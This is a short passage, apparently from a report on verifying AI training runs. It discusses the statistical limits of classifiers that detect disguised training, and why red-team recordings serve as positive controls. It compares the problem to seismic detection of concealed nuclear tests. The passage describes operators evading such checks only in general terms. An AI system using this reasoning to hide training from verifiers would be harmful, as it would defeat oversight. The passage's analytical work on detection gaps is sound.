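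Even a large programme of this kind can't prove that a classifier would detect an attack nobody has tried. If the classifier caught all 20 unseen families in a test, up to about 14% of all possible families could still defeat it, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the 20 are a random sample, which they aren't, and an operator needs only one family that works. Rahman and Tajdari expect real operators to try tactics they can't anticipate, and Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to the strategies they tested.

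With an uncontaminated reference, Kimpson's signature check flagged nearly all the disguised training in his recordings, even though it had not learned from any disguised examples. But nobody had adapted those disguises to evade his check, and they did not include the family that was hardest for the earlier classifiers. A verifier using this method therefore also needs red-team recordings as positive controls.

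The seismic record has a similar gap, because very few of the roughly 2,000 known nuclear explosions were designed to give weaker signals. Seismologists therefore have hardly any known cases for measuring how often they would miss a test a country was trying to hide.
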